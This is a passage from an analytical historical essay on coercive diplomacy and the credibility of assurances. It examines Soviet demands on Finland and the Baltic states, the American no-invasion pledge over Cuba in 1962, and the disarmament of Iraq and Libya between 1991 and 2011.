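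For about eight months the Soviet government largely kept this promise. Then, in mid-June 1940, Molotov accused all three Baltic governments of plotting against the Soviet Union. He demanded that each country form a new government and admit as many Soviet troops as he chose to send. With Soviet garrisons already inside their borders, all three gave in without organised military resistance. In July, Soviet officials supervised elections in which voters could choose only approved candidates. The new parliaments applied to join the Soviet Union, which had absorbed all three countries by 6 August.

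The Baltic governments' first concession to the Soviet Union made its second demand almost impossible to refuse, an outcome the Finns had tried to avoid. They had as much reason as Finland to distrust Soviet promises, but they complied with the first demand because they believed the threat and saw no prospect of surviving a war. Coercion worked in that case even though the Soviet Union's overwhelming power made its assurance worth very little.

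### Were Soviet aims limited?

Ziemke, an American military historian, doubts that Stalin ever wanted only to make Leningrad safer. He argues that Stalin had always considered recovering Finland and the Baltic states, which had belonged to the Russian Empire, essential to Soviet security and to control of the Baltic coast. In June 1939, before any pact with Germany, Stalin ordered a plan for a "counterblow" against Finland in case of a Finnish provocation. By itself, that order is weak evidence for Ziemke's view, since armies plan for many wars that their governments don't intend to start.

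The Kuusinen government is stronger evidence that Stalin wanted to control Finland. Keyes, a political scientist, argues that a Soviet victory would have turned Finland into a puppet state or even a Soviet republic, and that Finland escaped very narrowly. He attributes the escape partly to a British and French plan to intervene, which gave Stalin a reason to settle quickly whatever his original aims had been. In his treaty with Kuusinen, Stalin promised some 70,000 square kilometres of Soviet Karelia in exchange for under 4,000 on the isthmus. He was willing to give far more land to a Finland he controlled than to an independent one, which suggests that control mattered to him at least as much as the distance to Leningrad.

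But Stalin's conduct in October and early November suggests he would have taken a deal. He dropped the mutual assistance pact, asked for far fewer troops in Finland than in Estonia, and haggled in person over individual islands. According to the diary of Georgi Dimitrov, who headed the Communist International, Stalin said on 25 October that the Soviet Union should strictly respect the Baltic states' internal order and not try to impose communism on them. He added that they would adopt it themselves in time. So he may have been sincere about restraint that autumn, while seeing the bases as a step towards something larger.

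Even if Stalin had sincerely intended restraint in 1939, it might not have lasted. Molotov issued his first Baltic ultimatum on 14 June 1940, the day German troops entered Paris. The fall of France removed the army that Stalin had expected to keep Germany busy in the west, and gave him a strong reason to tighten his hold on the Baltic coast. If Finland had accepted his terms in October 1939, it would have faced him in the summer of 1940 with a Soviet garrison at Hanko and weaker defences on the Karelian Isthmus.

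Stalin would probably have asked Finland for more if it had accepted his demands in 1939. Even after the peace treaty, the Soviet government demanded in July 1940 the right to run military trains across Finland to Hanko, as the Foreign Ministry of Finland (1940) recorded, and the Finns later agreed. But further demands would not necessarily have led to annexation. Hanko would have held a much smaller garrison than the ones in the Baltic states, and Finland had a larger army than any of those states. In the summer of 1940 the Soviet Union had its base at Hanko and held Finland's old defensive line, yet it didn't invade. The Finns' performance in the winter had presumably made another war less attractive, though the fighting had also cost them land and men that they would have needed in one. By the autumn they had German support as well. When Molotov visited Berlin in November 1940, he told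 Hitler that he wanted to settle the Finnish question on the same scale as in Bessarabia, which the Soviet Union had seized from Romania that summer. Hitler, who wanted Finland's nickel and timber, told him that there must be no new war in the Baltic.

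## The American pledge not to invade Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove the nuclear missiles it had secretly installed in Cuba. Six days after President John F. Kennedy made the demand public, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The missiles had left both countries by the end of April 1963, and the United States did not invade Cuba during the rest of the Cold War. The Soviet Union therefore got roughly what it had been promised, unlike the Baltic governments that had complied with Soviet demands in 1939. It is harder to establish whether the promises persuaded Khrushchev to comply, because he also had good reason to fear a war.

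### The demand and the threat

In April 1961 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs with American help, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them. Khrushchev maintained that he sent the missiles to prevent a second invasion. When Kennedy announced their discovery on 22 October 1962, he also announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine". The blockade could keep further weapons out, but to get the ones already on the island removed, Kennedy relied on the prospect of air strikes or an invasion.

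On 27 October Soviet forces shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. That evening Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to talk to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published Dobrynin's cable about the meeting. According to the cable, Robert Kennedy said that the government was determined to get rid of the bases, by bombing them if necessary, and that he needed an answer the next day. He called this a request, not an ultimatum. In his memoir he recalled saying more bluntly that if the Soviet Union did not remove the bases, "we would remove them."

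### The letters of 26 to 28 October

Khrushchev was the first to propose exchanging the missiles for a promise. In a private letter of 26 October (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*; Khrushchev, 1962), he offered to declare that Soviet ships bound for Cuba would carry no arms. Kennedy would declare that the United States would not invade Cuba or support anyone else who intended to. Khrushchev wrote that Soviet military specialists would then have no reason to stay, and the question of armaments "would disappear". He did not say outright that he would withdraw the missiles.

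On the morning of 27 October, Khrushchev broadcast a second message with added demands. He wanted the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey and both governments to make their pledges before the United Nations Security Council. Kennedy answered Khrushchev's letter of 26 October and left Turkey out of his reply. He wrote that if the Soviet Union removed its weapons under UN supervision and undertook not to bring them back, the United States would lift the blockade and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba". Khrushchev accepted by radio on 28 October, saying he regarded Kennedy's statement with "respect and trust". Kennedy replied before the official text had reached him, and the White House released his reply that afternoon (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

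The two men did not describe quite the same promise. Khrushchev thanked Kennedy for undertaking that there would be "no attack, no invasion", but Kennedy had mentioned only invasion. Nor had Kennedy taken up the request that he deny support to other forces. He had said merely that he was confident other governments in the hemisphere would give similar assurances, which did not cover armed exiles. The State Department later printed the main passages in *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*, a chapter of its documentary series *Foreign Relations of the United States*. The wording kept changing after the crisis:

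| Date | Whose wording | What the United States would promise | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October 1962 | Khrushchev | Not to invade, and not to support others who meant to | No arms on Soviet ships bound for Cuba |
| 27 October 1962 | Khrushchev | Not to invade or interfere in Cuba, to restrain others, and to remove its missiles from Turkey | Removal of the missiles in Cuba, with checks on the spot if Cuba agreed |
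| 27 October 1962 | Kennedy | "Assurances against an invasion" | Removal under UN supervision, and safeguards against their return |
| November 1962 | American draft declaration | Not to invade | No Cuban subversion, and no threat to other countries in the Americas |
| August 1970 | Henry Kissinger, for President Nixon | Not to use military force to change Cuba's government | No offensive or nuclear weapons in Cuba |

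### The secret promise about Turkey

At their meeting on the 27th, Dobrynin asked Robert Kennedy about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Kennedy replied that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty in removing them, but that he would need four or five months and could say nothing in public. NATO had formally decided to put the missiles there, and an announcement that Washington was withdrawing them on its own would damage the alliance. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, later wrote that Robert Kennedy had instructions to add that any Soviet reference to this assurance would void it.

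Khrushchev tried to get the arrangement in writing. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) reports that on 29 October Dobrynin delivered a private letter confirming it, and that Robert Kennedy handed it back the next day. Kennedy said that the government would keep its oral promise, but that such a letter might surface one day and do irreparable harm to his career. American officials denied for more than 25 years that they had made a deal. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, who had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir, admitted that he had cut the diary passages that described it.

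The administration kept the promise, at some expense. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Nuti, 2023) traces the negotiations with Turkey, whose generals regarded the missiles as a sign of American commitment and were slow to give them up. Washington offered early delivery of fighter-bombers, reversed planned cuts in military aid, and sent a submarine armed with Polaris missiles to visit the port of Izmir. It also withdrew the Jupiters in Italy, which Robert Kennedy had not mentioned to Dobrynin, so that the withdrawal from Turkey would attract less notice. The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, nearly six months after the meeting.

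Kennedy kept his promise to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey, although hardly anyone knew he had made it. Khrushchev may have had some leverage over him, since Robert Kennedy's anxiety about the letter recording the promise suggests that exposure would have been damaging. But Kennedy also gave up little. The Jupiters were obsolete and vulnerable, and Polaris submarines could take over their targets, which is why Khrushchev himself later called the pledge "symbolic". Kennedy had also promised to do one thing by a certain time, so Khrushchev would soon know whether he had done it. Khrushchev could never confirm in the same way that Kennedy had kept a promise not to invade, because that promise had no end date.

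### Why nobody signed the pledge

Kennedy had made his public pledge conditional on UN inspection in Cuba. Khrushchev had not consulted Castro before accepting, and Castro refused to admit the inspectors unless inspectors could also visit the exiles' training camps in the United States. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) notes that Washington also insisted on the removal of Soviet IL-28 bombers, which Moscow had promised Castro he could keep. To the Cubans this looked like a second demand, made soon after the first. Kennedy could answer that his letter of 27 October had covered every weapons system "capable of offensive use". He lifted the blockade on 20 November, after Khrushchev agreed to remove the bombers too.

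Nine days later Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, came to the White House to discuss a final settlement. According to the National Security Archive's *Record of Conversation between J. Kennedy and A. I. Mikoyan* (1962), American negotiators had rejected a protocol that the Soviet Union had drafted with Cuba. Washington and Moscow had agreed to submit declarations to the Security Council instead, but could not agree on their contents. Mikoyan objected most to the American condition that Cuba refrain from subversion. He said it would let Washington interpret Cuba's conduct for itself and decide when the promise not to invade had lapsed. He would accept a ban on subversion only if Cuba's neighbours took on the same obligation.

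Kennedy said that the United States was not preparing to invade, but that he wanted to be very careful about any document for the UN because it would bind him for as long as he was president, perhaps for six years, and nobody could guarantee that the Soviet Union or China would not send missiles to Cuba in the meantime. He also worried that Castro might feel free to stir up revolution elsewhere if sure of his own safety. The administration had taken a similar position in a secret message it prepared for Castro during the crisis. The National Security Archive's *RFK Papers Unveil Original Draft Cable Showing Kennedys Secret Approach to Castro* (2012) compares that message with an unused draft. One version offered safety from invasion to a Cuba "clearly committed to a peaceful course", while the other ruled out only an invasion without the approval of the Organization of American States, a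 regional body that included the United States.

On 11 December Khrushchev appealed to Kennedy to register the commitments with the UN. He pointed out that he had already carried out his side of the bargain, while the American side was "of a long-term nature", so Kennedy could not demonstrate his compliance in the same way. He hoped that the guarantee would outlast Kennedy's time in office. Kennedy answered that he still needed assurances about the weapons and Cuban aggression. The talks in New York then petered out without a signed declaration or treaty. In 1970 Kissinger's staff described the result as an implicit understanding that the two governments had "never formally buttoned down".

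### Sabotage, and the reaffirmation of 1970

The pledge's narrow wording allowed other kinds of force. When Mikoyan complained that raiders had recently fired on hotels in Havana, Kennedy agreed that such raids broke American law and said they served no practical purpose. Yet in June 1963 he approved a new CIA programme of sabotage in Cuba. The programme was consistent with a promise not to invade, but not with the promise of "no attack" that Khrushchev had thanked Kennedy for.

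In August 1970 the Soviet government was still complaining about sabotage from American soil. On 4 August its chargé d'affaires in Washington, Yuli Vorontsov, asked Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, to confirm the 1962 understanding, and said that an oral statement would do. Three days later Kissinger told him that the United States would not use military force to change Cuba's system of government. Kissinger could also point to the Coast Guard's recent escort of a Soviet tanker. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode records that the Coast Guard sent a cutter because the FBI had heard that exiles from Miami planned to sink the ship.

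Within weeks American officials concluded that the Soviet Union was building a submarine base at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast. In *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger told Nixon he had warned Dobrynin that the United States would do whatever was necessary to stop the base, but would treat the matter as a training exercise if the ships left. Officials had pretended in public to be unsure what was there, so that Moscow could withdraw without embarrassment. The Soviet government denied that it was violating the 1962 understanding and said it would keep to it if Washington did. Later in October, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dobrynin said that his government now considered the exchanges since August part of the understanding too.

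### Why Moscow accepted a promise that Castro distrusted

Khrushchev explained his decision to the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný on 30 October, in a conversation recorded in the Wilson Center's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962). Castro had warned him that an American attack was imminent, and Khrushchev could not be certain that Castro was wrong. He said the missiles had served their purpose by extracting the American promise, and had little other military value because the Soviet Union could hit the United States from elsewhere. When Castro objected that the Americans might break their word, Khrushchev conceded, "Of course, they cannot be trusted." But he told Novotný that one could not go to war over that, and that it would now be harder for the Americans to attack Cuba in front of the whole world.

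Khrushchev was defending himself to an ally, Novotný, and had every reason to present a retreat as a victory. He also misled Novotný by saying that he had dropped the demand about Turkey. Still, he made the same claim in notes for a letter to Castro, concluding that he had achieved his goal because he had "wrung a statement from America" (Khrushchev, 1962, *Notes of N.S. Khrushchev*). The following January he told Castro that Cuba had won a "truce", a word that implies less confidence.

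The inequality x + qL < tW implies that a target in Khrushchev's position should comply even if it doubts the assurance. The concession (x) was small, the war he risked by refusing (W) could have been nuclear, and the loss from a broken promise (L) would have fallen mainly on Cuba. Castro had the Bay of Pigs as evidence of what Washington might do. He wanted an end to the American embargo, the raids and the naval base at Guantánamo, and the pledge gave him none of these. When he discovered in 1963 that Khrushchev had also bargained over Turkey, he took it as proof that Moscow had used Cuba as a bargaining chip. Herbert Marchant, the British ambassador in Havana, was more optimistic. He wrote in November 1962 that it was better to be humiliated than wiped out, and that with an American guarantee and Soviet aid it was hard to see what could unseat Castro.

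### Did the threat do the work?

About two weeks after the crisis, a Pentagon study concluded that the Soviet Union had withdrawn because it saw that it would have to fight in Cuba and would lose. On this view, the pledge merely helped Khrushchev save face. Considerable evidence supports this view. Khrushchev proposed his bargain only after the blockade had begun, and he started removing the missiles without a signed agreement. Kennedy also told Mikoyan that he had already said he did not intend to invade, to Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961 and publicly in September and October 1962. If so, Khrushchev gave up his missiles for a promise close to assurances Kennedy had already given without asking for anything in return.

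The Pentagon's analysts did not know that Kennedy had secretly promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. He had told three former presidents that he had refused to trade them, and he helped friendly journalists write an account in which Khrushchev simply backed down. A generation of officials and scholars thus learned about coercion from a version of the crisis that left out one of Kennedy's assurances.

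In *We All Lost the Cold War*, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein point out that, according to Dobrynin's cable, Robert Kennedy told him the Soviet Union would undoubtedly strike back somewhere in Europe if the United States bombed the bases. Someone trying only to make a threat more credible would hardly volunteer that. They think Kennedy was asking for help in avoiding a war, and that threat and concession together succeeded where compellence alone "might have failed". The evidence supports no stronger claim. The danger of war best explains why Khrushchev acted so quickly. But he had asked for the pledge before the United States offered it, and if he expected an invasion, removing the missiles without a pledge would have left Cuba more exposed than before. The pledge could therefore have reassured him as well as saved his face.

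### What made the promise believable

The text of the pledge can't have reassured anyone much. Kennedy had made it conditional on UN inspections that never took place, so on a strict reading it never came into force.

Khrushchev put more weight on publicity, and both leaders acted as though a formal commitment would matter. Khrushchev pressed for one, and Kennedy avoided it. But breaking his word probably wouldn't have hurt Kennedy much at home. His critics, Nixon among them, accused him of being too soft on Cuba, and an invasion might well have pleased them. It would have hurt him more abroad, where governments had watched him make the bargain. Publicity also can't explain why he kept his secret promise about Turkey, or why Nixon privately renewed the pledge eight years later.

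The Soviet Union's ability to retaliate protected it better than it protected Cuba. Khrushchev reminded Kennedy on 26 October that each side would receive whatever it hurled at the other, and Washington could not follow its success with further demands on Moscow, as Stalin had done with Estonia. But Soviet nuclear weapons did not prevent the Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961 or stop Khrushchev from fearing another attack.

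The limits of the demand probably mattered more. Kennedy asked for the removal of certain weapons, not of Castro, and American aircraft could watch the missile sites without inspectors on the ground. Giving up the missiles put the Soviet Union back roughly where it had been that spring, whereas a Finnish concession at Hanko would have put Soviet troops behind Finland's main defences.

The United States also needed the Soviet Union to keep such weapons out of Cuba after the missiles had gone, and an American invasion would have ended any Soviet obligation to do so. In their exchanges of 1970, each government treated its promise as conditional on the other's. The Baltic states had nothing comparable to withhold once Soviet garrisons had arrived.

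None of this proves that the pledge restrained Washington. If Kennedy was telling Mikoyan the truth, he had not wanted to invade anyway, so he gave up little by keeping the promise. The sabotage programme is a more revealing test, because his administration did want to weaken Castro, and it carried out sabotage that the wording of the pledge did not rule out.

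## Disarmament demands on Iraq and Libya, 1991-2011

Kennedy wanted certain weapons out of Cuba but did not demand Castro's removal. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States demanded that Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, but American presidents also said they wanted Saddam Hussein gone. Iraq destroyed its weapons but remained under sanctions until American forces invaded in March 2003. That December, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up similar programmes after American and British officials told his government they did not seek his overthrow. He had better relations with both countries until 2011, when they joined a bombing campaign that helped Libyan rebels overthrow him.

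### The terms of 1991

Iraq seized Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove its army out the following February. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, dated 3 April 1991, set the conditions for a formal ceasefire. Iraq had fifteen days to declare its weapons. It then had to let inspectors destroy or remove its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would handle the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) would handle the rest.

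The Council already had a trade embargo on Iraq, and paragraph 22 set out the conditions for lifting part of it. Once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had disarmed, the ban on Iraqi exports, including oil, would have "no further force or effect". The Council made a vaguer promise about the ban on selling goods to Iraq, which it would review every sixty days in light of the government's "policies and practices".

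Even the definite promise depended on the Council's agreement, which the United States could veto. Less than seven weeks later, a reporter asked President George H. W. Bush whether sanctions could end with Saddam still in power. Bush promised to abide by the UN resolutions, but then said he did not want to lift sanctions "as long as Saddam Hussein is in power" (Bush, *The President's News Conference With Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany*, 1991). The energy newsletter MEES reported the same day that the US and British governments both held this position (*US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions*, 1991).

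The next administration took the same position. In *Policy Speech on Iraq*, delivered in March 1997, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright (1997) rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. She said that Iraq had to prove its intentions were peaceful by obeying every Security Council resolution, and that the evidence was overwhelming that Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful". But she said a change of government could lead to a change in American policy. Iraq's ambassador to the UN replied the next day in the Government of Iraq's *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq*, quoting paragraph 22 and accusing her of contradicting it.

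He was right about exports, because the Council had tied that ban only to disarmament and compensation. Albright had a stronger case on imports, and she had good reason to distrust a government that had lied to inspectors for years. But she had told Saddam that he could never pass her test. That November, President Bill Clinton said sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he [Saddam] lasts," in a remark collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy, an American advocacy group.

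### What Iraqi leaders made of it

Iraqi officials naturally complained in public. Pauly uses recordings of Saddam's meetings with his advisers to show that they made the same complaint in private. In August 1991, Saddam said he had given up his missiles and his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and had received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange.

Iraq secretly destroyed its banned weapons in the summer of 1991, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a Harvard seminar. It also destroyed many of the records that could later have proved this, and it went on hiding what the programmes had been. Saddam's advisers hoped that inspectors would find nothing and leave quickly. When inspectors produced evidence of a particular site or programme, Iraq usually admitted to that one and kept quiet about the others. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in an article with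 the same main title, argues that continued denial kept the sanctions in place, but that further revelations also made their removal less likely.

Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan on 7 August 1995 and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. Saddam's government assumed that he would tell them everything, so it packed its hidden documents into boxes, locked them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm, and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) concluded years later that this had been a genuine attempt to disclose the programmes while saving face. But at the time, the papers revealed a larger biological weapons effort than the UN had suspected, and Western governments took them as proof of how well Iraq could hide things. UNSCOM opened a new investigation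 into Iraqi concealment, which led it to ask for access to Saddam's palaces.

By 1998 Saddam was telling colleagues that Iraq had carried out 95 per cent of the resolutions in three years and might spend another ten on the rest. He assured them that Iraq had no weapons left, "not even one screw". He had told them several times that the choice was between sanctions with inspectors and sanctions without them, and in August he stopped cooperating. In October the US Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to seek his removal, and in December American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days.

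Saddam may have been playing to his own officials in these meetings, but Rolf Ekéus, who ran the UNSCOM inspections until 1997, came to much the same view of American policy. He said later that his strategy could work only if Iraq could expect sanctions to end once it disarmed, and that it was politically impossible for American leaders to lift them. France and Russia would have eased sanctions in stages, but the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. In April 1995 the Council did offer to let Iraq sell up to $1 billion of oil every ninety days to pay for food and medicine, but the aim was to relieve civilian suffering rather than to reward disarmament, and Saddam at first refused.

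### The demands of 2002 and 2003

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush threatened to invade Iraq if it did not disarm. His administration never settled whether its goal was to disarm Iraq or remove Saddam, according to the historian Melvyn Leffler, whom Pauly cites. In April 2002 Bush told an interviewer he had decided that Saddam had to go. In 2003 the political scientist Robert Jervis, quoted by Cebul and colleagues, complained that Washington had weakened its threats by refusing to promise that Saddam could stay in power if he gave up his weapons.

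Saddam nevertheless let inspectors back in that November, and Iraqi officials searched almost frantically for evidence and witnesses to give them. Pauly admits that his theory does not explain this cooperation. The most likely reason is that an invasion would have been so much worse than sanctions that Saddam would take even a small chance of avoiding it. But he had almost nothing left to surrender, and the inspectors focused on missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about thirty kilometres. In February 2003 an Iraqi official told Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, that war was coming whatever either of them did. In March Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave the country but said privately that American troops would go in even if he left, so by then the United States was no longer offering Iraq a way to avoid war.

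After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to look for weapons of mass destruction. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* reported that the group found no stockpiles. Bush later wondered why Saddam would risk a war he was almost certain to lose if he had no such weapons.

One answer is that Saddam was more afraid of Iran. The Survey Group, led by Charles Duelfer, concluded that he had deliberately left it unclear whether he had banned weapons, mainly to deter Iran, according to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster. In *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of its report, the group found that he believed chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and that his arsenal had kept the coalition from advancing further in 1991. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry quotes Duelfer's finding that Saddam wanted to end sanctions while keeping the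 ability to rebuild his weapons, although the Survey Group found no written plan to do so.

Another explanation is that Saddam Hussein misjudged the threat. Cebul and colleagues cite evidence that he expected other great powers to restrain the United States. In one of the 1998 recordings, he agrees with an adviser that a full-scale invasion is unlikely, though he expects bombing.

Both explanations have some force for 2002 and 2003, but less for the 1990s. Saddam can't have doubted the threat of sanctions, because Iraq was already under them. Fear of Iran gave him a motive for secrecy, but it does not explain why he repeatedly told his own advisers that disclosure brought Iraq nothing. The lack of a believable assurance best explains his decision to stop cooperating in 1998. Braut-Hegghammer also points to Iraqi officials' failure to carry out orders reliably, which neither Saddam nor Washington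 fully controlled. Some officials kept acting as though they had something to hide even after Saddam told them in August 1995 to cooperate fully.

### Libya's secret talks

Libya had been under American pressure for even longer. Gaddafi started a nuclear weapons programme in 1970, soon after taking power. In 1986, after Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a Berlin nightclub full of American soldiers, American aircraft attacked Libya and hit one of Gaddafi's homes. In 1988 Libyan agents bombed an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland, and in 1992 the Security Council imposed sanctions. A senior Libyan official later told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had tried to offer up its nuclear programme before those sanctions began but got a cool response. Pauly argues that Gaddafi had nothing to gain by disarming at that time because the United States wanted him gone.

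In 1998, the United States and Britain offered to end the UN sanctions if Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects for trial. The separate American sanctions would remain until Libya dealt with its weapons. Gaddafi surrendered the men in April 1999, and the UN Security Council suspended its sanctions. Saddam never saw a specific concession promptly bring the relief his opponents had promised in return.

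Secret talks with American and British officials began the next month. William Burns, an American diplomat who led the talks in 2001, told the Libyans that Washington had "no interest in regime change", but they remained nervous. Meanwhile, in late 2001 or early 2002, Gaddafi's officials paid A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology on the black market, between $100 million and $200 million for a uranium enrichment plant with 10,000 centrifuges.

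Early in 2003 Gaddafi's son Seif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya wanted to clear the air about its weapons. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of Britain's MI6 then met several times with Musa Kusa, the head of Libyan intelligence. The Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees. The Americans and British answered that Libya would have to give up its weapons first. Gaddafi's son later said that his father had suspected an ambush. Gaddafi feared that if he admitted to having a weapons programme, Washington would use that as grounds for attacking him, and he told his foreign minister that the Americans wanted to implicate him as they had implicated Saddam.

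Neither side took its biggest step until the other had taken several smaller ones:

| Date | What Libya did | What the United States and Britain did |
|---|---|---|
| April to September 2003 | Negotiated, but denied having banned weapons | Refused guarantees before disarmament; Blair promised a "positive response" |
| October 2003 | Admitted an inspection team, but called its nuclear work peaceful | Seized centrifuge parts bound for Libya and told only the Libyans |
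| November 2003 | Agreed to a second inspection | Played a secret recording of Khan and delivered a friendly message from Bush |
| 1-12 December 2003 | Admitted its nuclear aims and gave up warhead designs | Kept the visit secret |
| 19 December 2003 | Announced that it would disarm | Publicly welcomed the decision |
| 2004 to 2006 | Let the equipment leave the country | Lifted most American sanctions and restored full diplomatic relations |

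The bargain nearly failed in the week before it was to be announced. American soldiers had just captured Saddam near Tikrit, and Gaddafi, who was watching on television, asked to postpone the announcement. He told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, by telephone that he did not want to look as if he had capitulated, and that he feared an American attack if he admitted to having banned weapons. Blair promised that the British and American governments would respond positively if he was explicit about the weapons and about getting rid of them. Gaddafi therefore disarmed relying on letters, a phone call and what officials had told his negotiators. He had no treaty, and the United States never gave him a formal written security guarantee.

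Libya gave up its nuclear programme and agreed to destroy its chemical weapons, scrap its longer-range missiles and admit IAEA inspectors. Everything it had bought from Khan had left the country by September 2004, but Libya still had some of its mustard gas in 2011.

Scholars disagree about how large a nuclear concession Gaddafi was making. Braut-Hegghammer calls the project "a plan" rather than a programme, because Libya lacked the engineers to make its purchases work. By the autumn of 2000 it had acquired only two of the more advanced centrifuges, and in 2002 it had just nine centrifuges of any kind running together. Pauly replies that Libyan leaders thought they were a few years from a bomb, and that Gaddafi would have judged the concession by that belief.

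### What persuaded Gaddafi

Sanctions gave Qaddafi a strong reason to want a settlement. They had cut Libya off from American oil technology, and in 2003 the country pumped half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s. A quarter of the workforce was unemployed. But he had been under American sanctions of some kind since the late 1970s, so they can't explain why he settled in December 2003 rather than earlier.

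The Bush administration credited the Iraq war for Gaddafi's decision to disarm. Vice President Dick Cheney often pointed out that Gaddafi had made his announcement five days after Saddam's capture. That timing is weak evidence, because the Libyans had already shown inspectors their most secret work by 12 December, and the capture made Gaddafi hesitate. The broader claim about the war is stronger. Pauly notes that the talks on weapons began in March 2003, before the invasion, but Seif al-Islam had approached the British while American troops were already massing in Kuwait, and his father could see that an invasion was coming. Pauly accepts that the war made Gaddafi more willing to risk a deal. Still, Gaddafi did not give in quickly after Baghdad fell in April. He was denying that he had any such weapons in September, and he was still importing centrifuge parts in October.

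Qaddafi's position shifted soon after the seizure of the centrifuge parts. The CIA had learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying them from Malaysia, and had it diverted to the Italian port of Taranto. John Bolton, a State Department official who did not know about the talks, wanted to announce the seizure at a press conference. Bush and Blair kept it quiet, and Allen and Kappes showed their evidence to Kusa. Libya admitted inspectors within two weeks.

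Pauly treats this mainly as reassurance, an example of his advice to show the target what the coercer already knows. By keeping the evidence private, the Americans and British also showed that they were not looking for an excuse to attack. Seif al-Islam told *Time* magazine that his father had realised he was dealing with "friends and sincere people", though he had reason to prefer that account to one in which Libya had simply been caught. The seizure was also a threat. In November Kappes told Kusa that in other circumstances the American secretary of state might have presented such evidence at the UN, as he had with Iraq.

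The effects of pressure and assurances are impossible to separate, and most of the evidence about Gaddafi's thinking comes from his son and the officials who negotiated with him. The record does indicate that he complied only after repeated assurances, and that he asked for another just after Saddam's capture, when his fear was greatest. Sanctions and the threat of war made him want a bargain. Without some promise that he could stay in power, he would probably have kept negotiating and buying centrifuges, as he had for several years.

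Libya could also prove that it was disarming, because it still had crates of equipment to hand over. This advantage over Iraq had little to do with American promises. Iraq had destroyed its weapons and many of its records twelve years earlier, so it could not prove that it had nothing left.

### The intervention of 2011

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and he sent his army to crush them. On 17 March the Security Council authorised the use of force to protect civilians. American, British and French forces began attacking Gaddafi's troops two days later, and NATO soon took over the campaign. In October NATO aircraft struck his convoy near Sirte, and rebels then killed him.

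Pauly argues that the United States and Britain both broke their word to Libya. Britain had gone further than the United States by putting its promise in writing. In a joint letter of June 2006, Britain and Libya each agreed not to use or threaten force against the other's "territorial integrity or political independence". Gaddafi had also kept his commitments on terrorism and nuclear weapons, as Burns later acknowledged in his memoirs. The campaign went beyond protecting civilians. In April 2011 the American, British and French leaders wrote in a joint article that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power.

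The counterargument is that the United States and Britain did not break a promise to Gaddafi when they intervened in 2011. In 2003 they offered him better relations and an end to their efforts to remove him in return for his weapons, but they did not promise to stay out if he turned his army on his own people. The British letter used the language of the UN Charter, which permits force that the Security Council has authorised. Cebul and colleagues say only that the United States "arguably" reneged.

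The second reading is a reasonable defence of the decision to intervene, but it is less useful to a government wondering whether to disarm, which will care more about whether Gaddafi survived than about the terms of the bargain. How the Obama administration reached its decision should worry such a government even more. Participants told the *New York Times* that nobody in the White House Situation Room had discussed what message an attack would send to other countries that Washington wanted to disarm. President Barack Obama recalled in his memoirs that a few younger staff members did warn that it might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the conversation moved on. Most of Obama's advisers seem not to have thought about the promise of 2003, and it did not restrain them.

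It is uncertain whether keeping his nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi. He might have had a bomb by 2011, or his engineers might still have been struggling with their centrifuges. He might also have faced an American attack much sooner.

On 22 March 2011, days after the attack on Libya began, a spokesman for North Korea's Foreign Ministry told the state news agency that the United States had used promises of security and better relations to coax Libya into disarming, and had then attacked it. He said that events had vindicated North Korea's policy of building up its military strength. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so Gaddafi's fall gave its leaders a further argument for keeping weapons they already had. Not every government drew the same lesson, since Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015.

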